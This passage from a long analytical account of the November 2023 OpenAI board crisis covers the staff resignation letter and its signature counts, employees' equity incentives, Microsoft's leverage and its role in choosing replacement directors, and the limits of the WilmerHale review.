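The signatories called on every director to resign after reinstating Altman and Brockman and appointing two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd". Otherwise the staff might leave for the group that Altman and Brockman were to run at Microsoft, which had promised jobs for everyone. DailyAI reproduced the letter, whose wording was less definite than most headlines about it. Signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign", although they also wrote that they would do so "imminently" if the board did not give way. Signing did not legally commit anyone to leave.

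Much of the letter was a complaint about the directors' behaviour. *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* reported that the signatories objected that the board had never given written evidence for its allegations. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* reported that they also accused the board of replacing Murati "against the best interests of the company" while her team was working round the clock on a settlement. They also quoted Toner's remark that OpenAI's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". Many employees probably learned of the remark from the letter, without Toner's explanation that she had been answering a lawyer.

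It is not clear who wrote the letter. Fortune (2023) understood that one of OpenAI's venture capital investors had helped draft it, while Business Insider later attributed it to a group of longtime employees who held a lot of equity, and both accounts may be true.

News reports gave different signature totals, mostly because the number kept rising. Tech Monitor took the first figure, 505 signatures from a staff of 700, from the journalist Kara Swisher. The usual staff count is about 770. McKay added time-stamped updates to *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* during the day. The highest count comes from The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), which cited people with direct knowledge.

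| Monday 20 November 2023 | Signatures | Share of 770 staff |
|---|---|---|
| First reports | 505 | 66% |
| 11:45 | more than 650 | 84% |
| 14:11 | more than 700 | 91% |
| 18:58 | more than 737 | 96% |
| End of the day | 747 | 97% |

A day later, Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) still gave "at least 725", which is probably an earlier count. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that the Associated Press had a copy of the letter but could not confirm that every signature came from an employee. The best estimate is therefore 747, give or take a few.

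### Loyalty and anger

Some of the support for Altman was clearly sincere. On Saturday night, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job, most employees publicly backed him and Brockman in what SemiAnalysis called "the night of a hundred hearts". On Tuesday, employee Chelsea Voss (chelseavoss, 2023) wrote that she felt safe expressing herself to OpenAI's leaders and chose "to continue building with these excellent leaders". She already had the public threat that most signatories wanted from the letter, so she did not need to add praise.

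Staff also had practical reasons to value Altman. Karen Hao interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI executives and employees for *Empire of AI* (2025), which describes Altman's great talent as persuading investors to pay for ever larger models. This gave researchers the chance to train those models, according to 中国企业家杂志's summary of her account, and gave anyone with equity a better chance of being able to sell it.

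However, employees gave up nothing by posting a heart emoji on Saturday night. Talks about Altman's return had begun by then, so anyone who expected him back had a reason to be seen supporting him.

Employees could also be angry with the directors without thinking highly of Altman. About two hours after the announcement, the company held an all-staff meeting. Hao recounts that Murati read out an employee's question about whether a particular incident had led to the firing, and that Sutskever replied that he could not give details. An employee who heard that might reasonably have concluded that the directors had no good reason. The letter fits this explanation fairly well, since it contains more criticism of the board than praise for Altman.

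### The share sale

When the board fired Altman, OpenAI was close to completing a tender offer, an arranged sale in which employees of a private company can sell shares to investors for cash. OpenAI's employees held "profit units" instead of ordinary shares. The Information's *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*, a report on the previous sale, explained that these were rights to part of the company's future profits. The previous sale had valued OpenAI at roughly $27 billion, and the new one, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, would value it at about $86 billion.

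The Information reported that weekend that the sale was in its final stages and might have closed as soon as December. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to take part no longer expected it to happen, or expected a lower price. That night, as staff worked to bring Altman back, the sale appeared safe again.

According to *The New Yorker*, Thrive put its investment on hold within hours of the firing and suggested that the deal would go through only if Altman returned. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that Thrive had not yet wired the money and was proceeding on the assumption that Altman would return.

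Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*, which summarises Business Insider's reporting, gives a typical equity package of $2 million over four years and base salaries starting at $300,000. As an illustration, an employee halfway through such a package might have vested units (those she has already earned) worth $1 million at the price of the previous sale. At the new price they would be worth $1 million × 86/27, or about $3.2 million.

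- If the sale goes ahead and she sells everything, she gets $3.2 million in cash.
- If investors cancel the sale and the units fall back to their earlier price, she has $1 million on paper and nobody to sell to. She has lost $2.2 million in value, and has no cash.
- If OpenAI collapses, she loses the full $3.2 million, or more than ten years of base salary.

This ignores tax and any limit on how much each person could sell, and assumes that a unit's price rises in line with the company's value. Longtime employees would often have had much more at stake.

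But many of the signatories probably had no equity to sell. OpenAI had about 400 employees around the time of the previous sale, in spring 2023, so roughly 350 of the 747 signatories must have joined since then. Start-up equity usually begins to vest only after a year. These newer employees would still have wanted their future units to be valuable, but the loss of this sale cannot explain why they signed.

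A reason to threaten to leave is also different from a reason to leave. Microsoft had promised to match the staff's pay, but only verbally, and one employee doubted that it would compensate them for the units they would lose. Marc Benioff of Salesforce also offered to match their pay, according to *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023). An employee who left could therefore probably keep the same salary, but her best chance of keeping the value of her units was for Altman to return to OpenAI.

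This may be why one former employee told Business Insider that the plan to join Microsoft was a bluff. Another employee thought colleagues would have gone but left for other AI start-ups at the first opportunity. A third, also quoted in DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), thought Altman was "not the best CEO" but said that millions of dollars in equity were at stake. These interviewees were few and anonymous, but they had little to gain by saying they were bluffing or motivated by money.

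### Why staying became costly

An employee who agreed with the directors might most want OpenAI to keep its staff and find a new chief executive. Her second choice might be for Altman to come back. She would like moving to Microsoft much less, but staying at an OpenAI that had lost nearly everyone else would be even worse.

If she expects most of her colleagues to stay, she should stay too and not sign the letter. Once she expects most of them to leave, she can't get her first choice, whatever she does. The best remaining outcome is Altman's return, and she can make it more likely by signing the threat to leave. Her signature then gives the next person a little more reason to expect most of the staff to go.

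The choice to stay or leave was what economists call a coordination game, because each employee's best choice depended on what they expected the others to do. The same 770 people, with the same opinions of Altman, might therefore all have stayed or all have left.

By Monday morning there was good reason to expect many employees to leave. The talks had failed, the directors had appointed Shear, and Microsoft had given Altman a place to bring colleagues. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed the staff letter, wrote that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern". He was predicting what his colleagues would do, and someone who distrusted Altman could have agreed with him.

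Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, seems to have reasoned in roughly this way. She told the jury in Musk's lawsuit that she had signed only because she feared employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to be even less committed to safety. She understood at the time that Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart. Campbell testified for Musk's side after leaving OpenAI, which had closed her team, so she had some reason to play down her support for Altman. But her explanation is plausible, and it is hard to see what else an employee with her priorities should have done that Monday.

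The later signatures are poor evidence of what those employees thought about Altman, because anyone who signed that afternoon could read that more than 80 per cent of the company had already signed. The first 500 signatures are more informative, because those employees had less reason to expect an exodus. They probably did want Altman to return, out of loyalty, anger at the board or concern for their equity.

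### Pressure, and the people who did not sign

If 747 of 770 people signed the letter, 23 did not, and some of those may have been on leave or missed it. With so few names missing, managers could easily have worked out who had refused. Anyone who expected Altman to return therefore had an obvious reason to sign.

Some of the pressure was more direct. People who hesitated received imploring calls and messages from colleagues, according to *The New Yorker*, and several employees told Business Insider that they had felt pressured to sign. The Mendocino Voice reported that McCauley had heard about "evil coup" calls from Altman and Brockman, which would be consistent with this pressure. If the two men did make those calls, they were giving employees an explanation when the directors were offering almost none.

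Leopold Aschenbrenner has given the fullest account by someone who refused to sign the staff letter. He was a researcher on the superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems more capable than people. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had not signed "despite pressure to do so". But he also thought by Monday morning that the directors should probably resign, because they had lost too much credibility with the staff. He objected to the letter because it did not call for an independent board. The signatories did ask for two "lead independent directors", but they suggested the names themselves and said nothing about the rest of the board.

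Aschenbrenner thought the most senior people who did not sign were Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher, and Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team with Sutskever. Both had left OpenAI by the time of the interview. A little more evidence suggests that safety researchers were less willing to sign. A reader checked a published list of 702 names for the nine people who had written an OpenAI paper on interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) and could have signed. Only five were on the list, compared with about eight expected at the overall rate. Nine people are a very small sample, though, and some of the other four may have signed later.

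OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in 2024, telling staff that he had leaked information, which he disputes. He says that before his dismissal, a lawyer asked him whether he and his team were loyal to the company and what he had been doing during the board crisis. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi took the departures of people who had refused to sign as evidence that many others had probably signed to protect themselves. That may be right, but employees who disagreed with OpenAI's leaders were more likely to leave anyway, and nobody deciding on that Monday could have known what would happen to those who refused.

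### Sutskever changes sides

The directors had not expected the staff to support Altman so widely. Hao writes that they thought OpenAI could carry on without him because Murati already handled much of its daily work. When they told her the evening before the firing, she said she was confident she could explain the decision to the other executives and Microsoft. By Hao's account, she was also the first to sign the letter.

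Keach Hagey, who wrote the Altman biography *The Optimist* (2025), reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that Sutskever had expected the staff to cheer. Sutskever had not spoken to her for the article. When OpenAI's lawyer read him that line in his deposition, he said he had expected neither cheers nor any other strong reaction. The lawyer asked why, and he answered only, "That's what I thought."

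Sutskever may have been less wrong about his colleagues' feelings than the letter suggests. Even if most of them had only mild opinions about Altman, nearly all of them could have signed once they thought almost everyone was about to leave. Sutskever seems not to have considered how they would react to each other.

Fortune reported that on Monday, three days after telling Altman he was fired, Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted taking part in the board's actions and had "never intended to harm OpenAI". He also signed the letter demanding that the board resign, although he was still a director himself. He later told the jury that he signed it to save the company. WIRED quotes him as saying, "I didn't want it to be destroyed."

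Sutskever had a lot of equity, and his lawyer would not let him say in the deposition what it had been worth. But he had opposed the merger with Anthropic that weekend, before the letter existed, which makes it easier to believe he cared about OpenAI's survival for its own sake.

Sutskever could sign the letter without changing his mind about Altman, and there is no sign that he did change it. Two and a half years later, he still stood by his accusation that Altman had shown a pattern of lying. His colleagues could not have known on Monday that he held this view, because they had not seen his memo. To them, his signature probably suggested that even the director who had delivered the news of the firing no longer believed the case against Altman.

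## Microsoft's leverage and the choice of the replacement board

The staff's threat to leave together was credible largely because Microsoft had offered to hire them all. Microsoft had no vote on who led OpenAI, but it supplied the company's computing power, had a licence to its models, and could afford to hire its whole staff.

### What Microsoft's contracts gave it

Microsoft had invested in OpenAI three times before the crisis. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 pretrial ruling in Musk's lawsuit, sets out the main terms of the investments.

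| Agreement | Microsoft's investment | Initial cap on its return | Rights to computing and technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | Exclusive supplier of cloud computing; exclusive licence to sell one model for a year |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | Wider rights to sell OpenAI's technology |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion | Wider rights again |
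| Total | $13 billion | $92 billion | |

The 2019 cap was 20 times the investment according to the ruling, which is a better source than The Fletcher School, whose figure is 100 times. The $92 billion total matches the return that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, projected to Microsoft's board in January 2023, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. Nadella testified that the return could just as easily have been zero.

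Because Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier, the directors could not easily have moved to Amazon or Google if Microsoft had stopped cooperating. Press reports that weekend suggested that Microsoft had delivered only part of the $10 billion, and that much of it would come as computing credits. Microsoft therefore still had money and credits to withhold, although its contracts may have limited its right to do so.

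The licence also protected Microsoft. By 2023 it covered everything OpenAI had developed before or during the agreement, except AGI, according to a filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath quotes. Microsoft could also place up to 20 employees at OpenAI. If most of OpenAI's researchers had moved to Microsoft, they could probably have kept working with much of the technology they had built.

During the crisis, Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". At the trial, Musk's lawyer asked him whether that meant Microsoft controlled OpenAI. According to Lopatto and Field, he explained that Microsoft supplied the computing below OpenAI's models, sold products such as Copilot above them, and offered other companies access to them. He said he had been trying to reassure people, but the remark also meant that Microsoft could survive a collapse better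 than OpenAI's board could.

Microsoft had a veto over some of OpenAI's decisions. According to an OpenAI memo from June 2019, which GeekWire found among the court exhibits, investors had to approve "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure and any merger or dissolution. Votes depended on each investor's contribution, and Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that these approval rights also covered OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. The veto was therefore probably still in force in November 2023, when the directors considered merging with Anthropic.

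Dismissing the chief executive was not among the decisions listed in the memo, so the directors did not need Microsoft's consent to remove Altman. No one at Microsoft threatened to cut off computing or money in the messages that GeekWire published. But on Monday 20 November, Nadella told Bloomberg that Altman would be working with Microsoft wherever he was, so the directors could not separate Altman from OpenAI's most important backer by dismissing him. Nadella also said that "surprises are bad" and that Microsoft would want changes to OpenAI's governance (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*).

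### The job offer and the $25 billion estimate

Microsoft began preparing to hire Altman more than a day before it announced the hire. At 7:42 on Saturday morning, Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea". At 8:25 that evening, he sent Altman a message from Smith saying that Microsoft had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (for "responsible artificial intelligence"), and could file them when the state office opened on Monday. Smith wrote that Microsoft would then fund the subsidiary and "support Sam in whatever way is needed", and Altman replied "kk".

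Altman therefore went into Sunday's talks at OpenAI with the option of joining the Microsoft subsidiary if they failed. Nadella, who was mediating the talks, had arranged that option. It is unclear whether the directors knew about the subsidiary then.

After the talks failed, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft "together with colleagues", and promised to quickly give them the resources they needed (Fortune, 2023). He did not say how many colleagues, but Microsoft soon made clear that it had a job for any OpenAI employee who wanted one.

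Nadella later confirmed in a deposition that taking on the OpenAI team would have cost roughly $25 billion. The money would have matched employees' pay and replaced the equity they stood to lose. The figure seems to have come from OpenAI's own chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap. Heath reports that Lightcap texted Altman and Nadella an estimate of $25 billion to pay employees for their equity, or $29 billion including Sutskever's vested units.

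The estimate works out to about $32 million for each of OpenAI's 770 employees. Since Business Insider had reported a typical equity package of $2 million over four years, founders and early employees presumably held much of the total. Sutskever's vested stake was worth about $4 billion. Siegler, a technology writer, doubted that Microsoft would have included Sutskever after he helped remove Altman.

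Microsoft might not have paid the estimated amount, since it was almost twice what the company had invested in OpenAI over four years. But the estimate shows that the people planning the move had considered the employees' equity, which some staff doubted at the time.

Nadella described the plan as defensive. In his deposition, he said that hiring the team "was definitely not my preferred thing", but that the worst outcome would have been for them to "go to our competition". Courthouse News reported that he told the jury he had wanted to "hang on to the band". This is believable because Microsoft had put scarce computing power into OpenAI instead of its own research teams and would have suffered badly if Google had hired OpenAI's team.

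Microsoft also had a reason to prefer that Altman return to OpenAI. Meyer (2023) pointed out in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* that hiring nearly all of OpenAI's staff would have looked like a merger to competition regulators. With Altman back, Microsoft could keep its investment and avoid that problem. According to People Matters' *Nadella defends Microsoft-OpenAI partnership in Musk v Altman courtroom showdown*, McCauley testified that Nadella seemed interested in restoring the old leadership, although Nadella denied having demanded it.

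### How the offer changed the directors' choice

A researcher who resigns alone can usually find another job, but she loses her colleagues, her project and the computers she needs for it. Microsoft could offer OpenAI's staff all of these, because it had already hired the leaders and invited their colleagues, and it had the computers and the licence. Salesforce offered to match the staff's pay, but it could not have given them jobs so similar to the ones they had.

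Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission. She said Microsoft's involvement had "significantly increased the credibility" of the staff's threats and given Altman much more leverage to demand his job back (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Her testimony is useful evidence because she was one of the people the threats were meant to persuade, though it also makes the directors' defeat look less like their own fault.

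Before Microsoft's offer, the directors could have hoped that some employees would calm down within a few weeks, or that those who left would join several different companies. OpenAI would then have been damaged but might have recovered under Shear. After the offer, they had to consider that almost the whole research team might be working at Microsoft within days, where no board with a nonprofit mission would oversee it. Letting Altman return on conditions at least kept that team under the nonprofit.

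Microsoft did not start the revolt, however. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman on Friday to express loyalty and say they would resign. Some of them would probably have left without Microsoft's help. The offer mattered most to people who wanted Altman back but would not have given up their work for him.

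Nadella told the jury that he had wanted to help OpenAI's board "get control of their own employees". Offering all of those employees jobs seems unlikely to have helped the board do that. He may have been trying to stop them from going to Google, but the offer still put pressure on the directors.

### The messages of 21 November

By Tuesday 21 November, Altman was negotiating his return, and Shear was talking to the directors. That morning, Altman wrote to Nadella and Scott that he had a "positive update, ish". They were then discussing a board of five. When Nadella asked whether Larry Summers was still part of the plan, Altman said Summers was confirmed but the other places were "still up in air".

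Altman then asked Nadella whether a particular candidate would be acceptable, and Nadella replied, "No." Over the day, he, Scott and Smith discussed more than a dozen people. The court first released the messages with most names blacked out, but GeekWire obtained an unredacted version after Nadella testified in May 2026.

| Person discussed | Background | Microsoft executives' response |
|---|---|---|
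| Diane Greene | Former head of Google Cloud | Scott: "Strong strong no"; Nadella also objected |
| Bing Gordon | Long-serving former Amazon director | Scott suggested him; Nadella objected |
| Belinda Johnson | Former chief operating officer of Airbnb | Scott called her "great"; Nadella liked the message |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | Nadella suggested her |
| Ursula Burns | Former head of Xerox | Nadella suggested her |
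| Anne Sweeney | Former Disney television executive | Smith suggested her as "solid, thoughtful, calm" |
| Leslie Kilgore | Former Netflix marketing chief | Smith suggested her; Scott agreed |

Scott also listed Amy Rao, co-chair of Human Rights Watch, and five people with experience running or financing companies: Emilie Choi, Julia Hartz, Ciporra Herman, Maynard Webb and Jeff Weiner. He offered to leave Microsoft for six months and take a seat, though he said he was not really serious. Nadella replied to that message with a thumbs down.

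Nadella testified that he opposed Greene and Gordon because of their ties to companies that competed with Microsoft in AI. Google and Amazon also had interests that could conflict with OpenAI's, so a careful OpenAI board might have had the same concern. But Nadella was speaking for Microsoft when he cited "our major competition with Google" to explain his objection to Greene.

Later that day, Altman proposed a smaller board of Bret Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Altman would be chief executive but not a director. Taylor would handle the investigation into Altman's firing, which meant that Altman was proposing who should oversee an investigation of himself.

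Smith warned Altman that the arrangement was too risky. "Your future would be decided by Larry," he said, calling Summers smart "but so mercurial". Altman said that after his conversations with Summers he would accept it, adding, "it's bullshit but i want to save this". He asked whether the Microsoft executives could live with it. Nadella asked if he could call Summers that night, and Altman sent him the number.

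After they settled the matter, Altman thanked them for their "partnership and trust" and said he looked forward to an arrangement "you can really depend on". OpenAI announced his return that night.

### Influence or advice?

Musk's lawyers thought the messages showed a commercial company helping to choose a charity's directors. One of them, Marc Toberoff, told reporters that Nadella had a duty to maximise Microsoft's profit and had personally vetted and approved the nonprofit's new directors. In a 2024 complaint, republished by HackerNoon, Musk had gone further and called the new directors "underqualified and compliant allies handpicked by Altman and blessed by Microsoft".

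Nadella replied that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. When a lawyer asked what options Microsoft would have had in that case, he said, "None," according to The American Bazaar. He also said that Microsoft had suggested 13 or 14 people and OpenAI initially chose none of them.

The messages support Nadella on several points. Altman did ask for his views, and Summers was already part of the plan. Microsoft could not keep Summers off the board, or at least chose not to try, even though its president thought he was too risky. Gordon's case is also weak evidence of a veto, because Scott had suggested him. Desmond-Hellmann joined the board in March 2024, but she could have been a good candidate regardless of who first suggested her.

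The rejection of Greene and Altman's question about whether Microsoft could accept his final proposal look more like a veto. GeekWire called the exchange something close to a "shadow veto". That seems about right for the people Altman was willing to propose, but it overstates Microsoft's control over the whole selection, because the directors also had to agree.

Nadella's answer that the board could ignore him was legally correct. But Altman was negotiating with the board and could refuse to return if he did not like the new directors. Because Altman was consulting Microsoft about which directors to accept, Nadella could influence the result without speaking to the board. Microsoft's offer to hire the staff also made it riskier for the directors to reject Altman's terms.

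The trial did not settle which side was right. In January 2026, Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled that there was enough evidence for a jury to consider whether Microsoft knew it was assisting a breach of duty. But that evidence concerned Microsoft's investments, not the choice of directors, and Musk's claims later failed because he had sued too late.

### What the departing directors won

The published messages come from Altman's side of the negotiation, so there is less evidence of what the directors demanded. The best evidence of their demands is the difference between what Altman wanted and what he got. D'Angelo kept his board seat, and Altman and Brockman did not get theirs back. According to press reports that Sunday, Altman's return had also depended on the board clearing him of wrongdoing, but he had to accept an investigation instead.

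The staff letter had suggested Taylor and Hurd as lead directors, but only Taylor got a seat. Microsoft did not get one, although Meyer cited a report that it wanted to join the larger board the first three directors were to create.

Altman had little reason to volunteer an investigation or to give up his seat, so the directors presumably insisted on both. He probably found the investigation easier to accept, since Shear had already promised one on becoming chief executive. Summers may also have been a concession. Altman's remark that he would "accept" Summers suggests that Summers was not his first choice, though the messages do not show who proposed him first.

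The departing directors had doubts about Taylor. McCauley testified that Altman had recommended him months earlier, when the board was looking for new members. She recalled that D'Angelo had interviewed Taylor then, and that Taylor had raised a concern about conflicts himself because he had known Altman for a long time and had many connections to him. She was not sure Taylor could make decisions about Altman impartially. It is to Taylor's credit if he raised the concern himself, but the directors still accepted him as chairman and as the person in charge of the investigation.

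This helps explain Smith's worry. D'Angelo had voted to fire Altman, and Taylor had been on good terms with Altman for years. If they disagreed about whether Altman should stay, Summers would have the deciding vote. Altman was therefore taking a risk that he would probably have avoided if he could have chosen the whole board.

Taylor testified that the outgoing board had formally appointed the new one. The outgoing directors' votes gave them some bargaining power, but they could use it only once. After they left, Taylor and Summers together held a majority and could add more directors, or bring Altman back onto the board, without asking Toner or McCauley.

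### The missing safety expertise

Rosie Campbell, the former OpenAI safety employee who had signed the staff letter, told the jury she was concerned that the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones, The Mendocino Voice reported. She was right that their experience differed, since Toner and McCauley had both worked in AI governance, while Taylor came from the software business and Summers from economics.

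Heath writes that the old board had considered Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra in its search for an AI safety expert. None of the four appears in the unredacted list of people Altman and the Microsoft executives discussed.

Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why nobody he suggested had a background in safety. He answered that he had proposed "mostly general business leaders" because he "didn't think the challenge was safety". He thought the board needed enough maturity to make sure OpenAI did not "blow up".

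Nadella had a point. The directors had not fired Altman over a dangerous product, and OpenAI had nearly lost its whole staff within a week. A small temporary board needed people who could calm investors, run an investigation and recruit more directors. Toner and McCauley's knowledge of AI governance had not helped them hold the company together.

But several of the complaints against Altman were about what he had told the board about safety reviews. Directors who know little about safety may find it harder to notice a misleading answer or know what to ask next. The new board was therefore probably better prepared to manage a crisis than to correct the information disadvantage that had contributed to this one. It could have made up for that by hiring advisers or adding safety specialists later, but the deal did not require it to.

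At the end of November 2023, OpenAI gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat on its board, which allowed Microsoft's representative to attend meetings and see confidential information. This partly addressed Nadella's complaint about surprises. It would probably also have made it harder for the directors to discuss dismissing Altman at a formal meeting without Microsoft finding out. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition regulators were examining its relationship with OpenAI, and said it no longer needed the seat because the new board had made enough progress.

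## What the WilmerHale review settled

The investigation that Altman accepted when he returned could have answered many of the open questions about his candour. WilmerHale, the law firm that carried it out, was able to ask OpenAI's lawyers what they had told Altman about GPT-4 Turbo and to check how many GPT-4 enhancements the safety body had approved. Outsiders still don't know whether it did either, because OpenAI published only a short summary of the findings, which doesn't mention any of these incidents.

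### How the review worked

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, two of the three members of the replacement board, oversaw the review as a special committee. They interviewed "several leading law firms", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023), and retained WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. Two senior partners in New York, Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin, led the work. Sahni, a former federal prosecutor, was about to become the firm's managing partner.

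Over the next thirteen weeks, WilmerHale's lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, the directors' advisers and OpenAI executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. This was a far bigger inquiry than the former directors had managed before the vote. Its scope seems to have been reasonably broad, since the lawyers examined the management and governance complaints that had reached the old board and further issues they identified themselves. OpenAI published the summary on 8 March 2024.

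As a private law firm, WilmerHale could not compel anyone to talk or put them under oath. OpenAI wrote that "many" employees had cooperated, which suggests that some may not have. Altman was also running the company throughout the review, so employees who criticised him were criticising their boss to lawyers hired by the company's board.

### What the lawyers found

WilmerHale concluded that the board's announcement of 17 November "accurately recounted" its decision and reasons, which makes it unlikely that the directors had a secret motive. The directors had written that they "concluded" Altman was not consistently candid, and they plainly had, but this does not mean they were right about him. An employer who says she dismissed her accountant because she had concluded he was stealing has given her reasons accurately, even if he is innocent.

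WilmerHale also found that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board led to the firing. Gerut (2024) pointed out in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* that OpenAI did not explain why the trust was lost. The published finding is consistent with either repeated lying by one side or poorly founded suspicion by the other.

According to the summary, the firing was not about safety, security, the speed of OpenAI's work, its finances or what it had told investors and other outsiders. This contradicts several theories popular in November 2023, including that the directors wanted to slow OpenAI down. It is consistent with Toner's earlier statement that the decision was "about the board's ability to effectively supervise the company" (Fortune, 2023). When Taylor and Summers later cited the finding against her and McCauley, Marcus objected that they were attacking a straw man.

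Three of the six incidents that McCauley later confirmed as factors in the firing concerned safety reviews. WilmerHale probably heard about them, and if so, it must have treated them as complaints about Altman's honesty rather than about whether the models were dangerous. That distinction is fair, but someone who read only the summary of the review would probably conclude that safety had nothing to do with the firing.

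The clearest criticism of the directors was about process. WilmerHale found that they had acted on an "abridged timeframe", without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to address their concerns. Toner and Sutskever have since conceded much of this under oath. But a full inquiry would not necessarily have cleared Altman, since OpenAI did not announce that WilmerHale's own full inquiry had disproved any of the complaints.

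WilmerHale judged the directors' intentions more kindly, finding that they had expected the firing to ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. Taylor went a little further, telling reporters on a call that the review had concluded that the board "acted in good faith". O'Brien and Hadero reported his remark for the Associated Press, but those words do not appear in the published summary. His remark still carries some weight, because he had no obvious reason to flatter the people he had replaced.

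### Permitted but not required

The two most quoted findings are that the board "acted within its broad discretion" in dismissing Altman and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". They can look contradictory. Gerut took them to mean that WilmerHale had absolved the board but also found that it should not have fired him.

WilmerHale found that the board had discretion to dismiss Altman or keep him, not that it should have kept him. A board has this discretion whenever the law neither forbids a dismissal nor requires one. Directors may not dismiss a chief executive for refusing to help them steal from the company, but they probably have to dismiss him if they discover that he is stealing from it himself. Most real cases, such as disappointing results or a loss of confidence, fall between these extremes.

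Neither finding required much of the person it favoured. OpenAI's board could dismiss a chief executive without cause, so it would have been surprising if WilmerHale had found that the directors exceeded their powers. And a chief executive can do a great deal wrong before his board has no choice but to fire him. Both findings could be correct in any of these situations:

- Altman repeatedly misled the board, and dismissal was the best response, although a reasonable board might have tried a formal warning first.
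- Altman repeatedly misled the board, but a warning and stricter reporting rules would have worked better.
- Altman did not mislead the board, and the directors made an honest mistake.
- Altman did not mislead the board, but he and the directors had fallen out so badly that one side had to go.

WilmerHale's finding that Altman's conduct did not require dismissal does not show that he never lied to the board. OpenAI did not publish the test WilmerHale used, and a board might reasonably keep a chief executive who had misled it if losing him would do more harm. If WilmerHale had found that Altman was candid, OpenAI would have had strong reason to publish that finding. Its absence may mean that WilmerHale concluded he was not candid, or that it never ruled on the question. The omission is weak evidence, but it does not support the view that he was candid.

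News coverage left out much of this. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) opened with a claim narrower than its headline, that the review had cleared Altman of any wrongdoing "that would have mandated being fired". Readers who saw only the headline would have thought that investigators had rejected the board's charge.

### The dispute over independence

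Ronan Farrow, who wrote *The New Yorker*'s 2026 investigation of Altman with Andrew Marantz, said in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that the departing directors had demanded the review as a condition of leaving. He also said Altman had "helped install" Taylor and Summers on the board. That is accurate, since Altman had proposed both men for the final three-member board and wanted Taylor to handle the investigation, but the departing directors had also voted for them.

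Taylor also had a business connection to OpenAI. O'Brien and Hadero noted that his start-up, Sierra, and D'Angelo's company, Quora, both ran AI chatbots that relied partly on OpenAI's technology.

A bigger problem was that Taylor and Summers were a majority of the board they were advising, so once the committee had decided, the full board's decision was close to a formality. Both also had strong reasons to keep Altman whatever WilmerHale told them. They had joined the board under a deal to bring him back, and dismissing him again could have set off another revolt.

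In December 2023, while the review was under way, Simon Gaugush, a former federal prosecutor, said it "feels more like a showpiece" to restore the confidence of investors and employees. James Park, a UCLA law professor, was more hopeful and thought it would help the new board make credible decisions. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* (2023) quoted both men before anyone knew the findings, so they were judging the review's purpose, not its quality.

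Taylor and Summers defended the review in their reply in *The Economist*, writing that they had carefully considered ample input from both Toner and McCauley. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever whether he had any reason to doubt that Taylor and Summers were independent. He said no, and added, "Nothing to my knowledge." WilmerHale had interviewed him, but when the lawyer asked about the integrity of the investigation, he said he was "too removed from those procedures" to judge, and he could not remember the firm's name. His answers therefore support the review only slightly, although he still believed his accusations against Altman and had no obvious wish to protect an inquiry that left Altman in charge.

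The findings are probably better evidence that WilmerHale did honest work. Lawyers who only wanted to please Altman would be unlikely to conclude that the board's announcement was accurate and that the directors were entitled to fire him. There is more reason to be suspicious of what the committee did with the findings and how much of them it published.

Toner and McCauley seem to have seen it much the same way. In a joint statement on the day the summary came out, they wished the new board well but wrote that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". They did not dispute any finding or accuse WilmerHale of bias. Two months later, in *The Economist*, they listed Altman's return to the board among the developments that boded ill for OpenAI's self-governance, The Star reported.

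### Findings that nobody wrote down

In March 2024, reporters noted that OpenAI had not released the full report. It now seems that no full report existed. Farrow said that he and Marantz had confirmed that WilmerHale delivered its findings only in oral briefings, which surprised many of the legal experts he spoke to and shocked people at OpenAI. OpenAI's published summary is consistent with this, since it describes WilmerHale as having "briefed" the committee several times and does not mention a written report.

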